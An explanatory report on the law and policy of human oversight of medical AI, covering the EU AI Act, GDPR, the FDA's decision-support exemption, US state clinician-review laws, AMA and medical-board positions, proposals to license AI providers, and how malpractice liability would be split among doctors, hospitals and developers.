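Few laws require a doctor to review every output of a medical AI system. European law will require that competent people be able to oversee these systems. American federal law exempts some software from regulation if clinicians can check the basis of its advice. Some states require a clinician to make certain decisions. The American Medical Association wants stricter rules, while other groups want states to license AI to treat patients.

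### Human oversight in the EU

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its heaviest requirements on "high-risk" systems. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before it is sold. That covers most software that informs a diagnosis or treatment, so it would cover the hospital's pneumonia model.

Article 14 sets the rules for human oversight in five paragraphs:

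1. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.
2. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
3. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The developer can build the safeguards in, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both.
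4. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.
5. When a system identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border uses are exempt.

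Article 14 does not mention doctors. Its fifth paragraph requires a check of every result for face recognition, so legislators could have required the same for medicine but did not. A hospital could plausibly comply while letting software clear normal chest X-rays by itself, as long as trained staff monitor the software and can reverse its reports or switch it off. Regulators still have to decide how much oversight is proportionate for such a system. The fourth paragraph also offers less protection than it appears to, because awareness of automation bias may not prevent it, as Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests.

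Article 26 of the EU AI Act covers organisations that use a high-risk system, such as hospitals. A hospital must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the system's purpose. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the system may be dangerous, the hospital must suspend its use and alert the developer and the authorities. Requiring authority and support would rule out a reviewer who can't stop a report, but the article sets no minimum time for reviewing each report.

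These duties don't apply yet. A package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. HaystackID's *Council Clears the AI Act Rewrite as the Enforcement Clock Keeps Ticking* lists medical devices in the second group. The Act's list of stand-alone systems includes software for triaging emergency patients, so some hospital software may face the earlier date. Products already on the market when the rules start to apply are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

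Until then, a hospital has to comply with the EU's medical device rules and its data protection law, the GDPR. The device rules require evidence of safety and performance, but not a doctor's review. The GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. If such a decision uses health data, it requires the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. It is unclear when a diagnosis counts as such a decision. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can count as one if lenders rely heavily on it. By the same reasoning, an AI's output might still fall under the rule if a doctor signs whatever the AI proposes.

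### The FDA's independent-review test

The US Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. As the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains, a 2016 law excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
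2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or published guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The pneumonia model fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how carefully a radiologist checks its output. A language model that reads a patient's notes and suggests an antibiotic might meet all four criteria, and its developer could then sell it without FDA review.

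The law firm Frier Levitt explains that, to meet the fourth criterion, the software or its label should state the intended use, the patients it is for and the inputs it needs. It should also describe in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm.

The FDA revised its guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Previously, software had to offer a list of options to be exempt from the agency's device rules. Now, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the FDA will not enforce those rules merely because the software gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate. This change may do little harm, since a list of options made radiologists worse at resisting wrong advice in Spitzer and colleagues' experiment.

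The National Law Review reports that, under the fourth criterion, the FDA now considers how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is. A doctor treating a suspected stroke, for example, may have no time to review anything. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not defined a time-critical decision. The guidance also doesn't cover software for patients.

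The fourth criterion applies to the software's design and purpose, so a developer can meet it by supplying the right information, without showing that doctors read it or catch errors. This is a serious gap, since the exemption makes sense only if doctors can do the checking that the FDA doesn't. Language models widen the gap because the explanations they give may not reflect how they produced their answers.

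The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Its advisers held public meetings about these devices in 2024 and 2025. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the agency is considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new framework. The AMA has called for oversight based on risk. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, wants the FDA to keep its current approach and avoid monitoring requirements that ignore how risky a product is.

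It is also unclear whether the FDA or the states have authority over AI that prescribes. An article from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the AI renewing prescriptions in Utah's pilot meets the FDA's definition of a device. Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate.

### State laws that require a clinician

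Several state laws in force apply to health insurers. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified professional to deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it isn't medically necessary. Software may still approve care by itself, which is sensible because a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. Nebraska passed a law in June 2025 that also requires a qualified professional's final review, according to Cooley's *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025).

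A 2025 Illinois law prohibits AI from conducting therapy or making therapeutic decisions independently, and requires a licensed professional to approve any treatment plan it generates. Nevada also restricts AI in mental health care. Texas has a broader rule, in force since September 2025, that requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. The Texas law comes closest of the three to the World Medical Association's idea of a physician in the loop.

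The list will probably grow. Penn LDI counted more than 250 state bills affecting AI in health care.

### What doctors' organisations want

In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies that call for AI to be an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". A resolution reproduced in Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) commits the association to seek laws requiring AI tools to be "used at the direction of the treating physician". The June policies also oppose replacing physicians' review with AI when insurers decide what to cover. The AMA wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic and data behind a denial, and it wants their software audited every year and after any significant change to the model, its training data or clinical guidelines.

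In October the AMA published a framework for AI agents under which, according to Bruce (2026), AI must earn clinical authority through evidence. In November it adopted a policy that AI cannot be licensed as a physician. These positions are hard to reconcile. If evidence can earn an AI clinical authority, then a good enough trial should sometimes justify letting it act alone, but the June policies seem to rule that out whatever a trial finds. The AMA also represents people whose income and status depend on whether AI can act alone. That is a reason to judge its arguments by results for patients, though it doesn't make them wrong.

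The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. A report by its ethics committee emphasised human accountability and informed consent (FSMB, 2024). The federation then set up a group to draft recommendations or model guidelines (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). The group's recommendations call for doctor-level standards for AI that delivers medical services, such as diagnosing a condition or renewing a prescription, according to Landi's *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI* (2026). They have no force until state boards adopt them. They seem to accept that some AI will act autonomously, which the AMA's June policies do not.

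### Licensing the software

The Cicero Institute, a conservative think tank, wants states to regulate AI much as they regulate doctors. In January 2026 it published the *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), which would create a new type of licensed health care provider for AI. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* explains how the licence would work. What a system needs depends on how independently it acts and how dangerous the condition is:

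| | Preventive care | Long-term or non-critical condition | Critical, urgent condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI gives information | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |
| AI gives advice | Exempt | Exempt | Licence |
| AI acts under supervision | Exempt unless it orders tests, drugs or devices | Licence | Licence |
| AI acts alone | Licence | Licence | Licence |

A new provider would spend two years under strict supervision before getting full access, and would have to carry malpractice insurance. Patients would have to consent to treatment by AI and could ask for a human review. The state would have to decide on each application within 90 days and use the least burdensome rule that deals with a documented risk. The institute argues that this would bring care to rural areas with few specialists, and that people already use consumer apps with no oversight.

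The insurance requirement is an advantage over an unregulated chatbot, because an injured patient would have someone to claim compensation from. The right to a human review is less useful, because it would be hardest to exercise in places with few doctors, and serving those places is the bill's main justification. The bill would also automatically recognise systems that the FDA has cleared, although very few of those have been studied for their effect on patients' outcomes.

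*Healthcare workers warn*, from AFT, a union that represents nurses and other health workers, reports objections that the bill would weaken patient protections and erode human relationships in care. The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a similar model law from ALEC, which drafts such laws for state legislators, defines fully autonomous AI as software that can diagnose, treat or prescribe without human supervision of each case. A bill in the Iowa Legislature uses similar categories.

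The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorises it and the FDA has cleared, approved or authorised the software. The bill doesn't specify which drugs or clinical settings it would cover, according to *Bill would allow AIs to prescribe FDA approved drugs*, a news report reproduced by Rep. David Schweikert's office. An earlier version died in committee.

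A licence could also be stricter than current practice. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) points out that language models don't fit the FDA's system, which was built around narrow tasks. Licensing would require new federal capabilities, and another group of researchers has proposed a federal Office of Clinical AI Oversight to provide them.

### Does somebody have to answer for each decision?

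Some ethical reasons for involving a doctor don't depend on accuracy. A doctor has a duty to put her patient's interests before her own. The consumer group Public Citizen objects that software holds no medical licence and takes on no professional duties, and that clinicians stay liable while AI companies try to avoid equivalent accountability. But a legislature could impose such duties on the companies, and a radiologist paid for each report she signs also has a conflict of interest.

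Patients also need someone who can answer for a decision. After a mistake, a patient can ask his doctor why she made it, and a licensing board can suspend her. But a person can answer for a system without approving each result. The director of a hospital laboratory is responsible for its blood tests, although no doctor checks every potassium reading before the laboratory releases it. This works because the staff can measure how often the machines are wrong and the director can stop using them. The need for accountability is therefore a good reason to put a named person in charge of an AI system, but a weak one for making a doctor sign every output.

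A patient can consent to treatment by AI only if someone tells him that it is AI, roughly how often it is wrong, and what the alternatives are. Even then, he has little choice if the alternative is a four-month wait. But a rule that always requires a doctor also overrides patients' wishes. Someone who understands the risk and would rather have an AI renew his prescription today has a reasonable complaint if the law makes him wait.

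The main objection to relying on the doctor's signature comes from the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that people who work with automated systems can end up taking the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. This protects the system, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. In one of her examples, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, investigators put much of the blame on the operators. A light on their control panel had gone out when the system sent a signal to close a valve, but the valve was still open.

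A doctor may be in the same position if she has to sign AI outputs that she can't properly check. If AI lets her treat more patients, she can be responsible for more errors even when each patient is safer. Suppose she treats 2,000 patients a year and makes an error with 1% of them, or 20. With AI she signs for 10,000 patients, and the error rate falls to 0.5%. Each patient is half as likely to suffer an error, but she is responsible for 50 errors instead of 20.

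Elish's argument doesn't show that hospitals should remove the doctor, because they could instead give her what she needs to check the AI's output properly. If they can't, her signature misleads patients into thinking she has checked it properly.

### One patient and two possible lawsuits

Suppose a 70-year-old man with pneumonia comes to an American emergency department. Most doctors would admit him, but the AI recommends sending him home with antibiotics. His doctor follows the recommendation, and he dies.

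To win a malpractice case, his family generally has to prove that the doctor had a duty to care for him, that she fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor, and that this caused his death. She clearly had a duty. Following the AI's recommendation does not by itself show that she met the standard, because the court will ask what a reasonable doctor would have done. Most doctors would have admitted him, so the family has a strong argument that she fell below it.

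Causation may be harder to prove. Many states require the family to show that proper care would more likely than not have saved him. If 30% of patients like him die when sent home and 10% die when admitted, admission would prevent 20 of every 30 deaths, or 67%, and the family can meet the test. If 20% die even when admitted, admission would prevent only 10 of every 30 deaths, or 33%, and the family might lose even though the AI and the doctor were both wrong. Some states instead allow a claim for the lost chance of survival.

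The family could also sue the hospital, either as the doctor's employer or for choosing or maintaining the software badly. Suing the developer is often harder, because the developer can argue that the doctor made the decision. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities. The developer escaped liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

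Now suppose that most doctors would send the man home, but the AI recommends admitting him. The doctor sends him home, he dies, and the AI turns out to have been right. Under the traditional standard, she is probably not liable, because she did what a reasonable doctor would have done.

In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, Price, Gerke and Cohen pointed out that the risk of liability gives doctors an incentive to follow usual practice and use AI only to confirm it. But AI is most valuable when it is right and usual practice is wrong, and doctors take a legal risk if they follow the AI in those cases. Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* summarises the article's advice, which includes learning when to use an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it.

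Jurors may be more likely to hold a doctor liable if the doctor rejected correct advice from an AI. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too, although the radiologist's reading was the same in both versions.

Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the legal standard of reasonable practice may come to include using AI. A doctor who ignored a well-tested system without a good reason might then be negligent even if she did what doctors had always done.

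### The dispute over who should pay

In late October 2026 the AMA published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and the organisations that install AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be expected to protect patients from harm by AI when they don't control how others develop and deploy the software, according to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*.

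The framework also targets indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). In these contract terms, one party agrees to cover another's losses. Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $600,000 and a hospital $400,000. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the full $1 million, and the developer has less reason to fix the fault.

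Bettelheim reports that in November the association went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It wants developers to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance. If a hospital, insurer or technology vendor requires doctors to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organisation to be responsible for the product's harmful errors.

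How much protection this would give depends on what "as intended" means. If a product's instructions tell the doctor to verify every output, she has arguably not used it as intended whenever she misses an error, so she gets almost no protection. If she only has to use the product for the right kind of patient, she could approve every output unread and still be protected. A legislature would need to say how much checking it expects, and it should not expect more than doctors can do in the time they have.

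Hospitals also generally support making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, because it is hard for a hospital to identify flaws in a black-box model. But a developer may not know that a hospital has started using a model designed for adults on children, or that each radiologist there has 30 seconds per report.

A fairer rule would make each party liable for the errors it could most easily have prevented. The developer can fix a fault in the model for all hospitals at once. The hospital decides where to install the model and how much time doctors have to review its output. The doctor can see when a patient is much sicker than his record suggests. The AMA's three-way division is close to this rule, but generally exempting doctors would weaken it when only the doctor could have noticed the problem.

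Public Citizen's *Group Sign on Letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards* (2026) warns that patients may struggle to find out who is responsible for an AI error and to get the records they need. The EU is trying to make this easier. Its new product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove that the developer was negligent. A court can presume a defect if the patient shows that one is likely and the technology is so complex that proving it would be excessively difficult.
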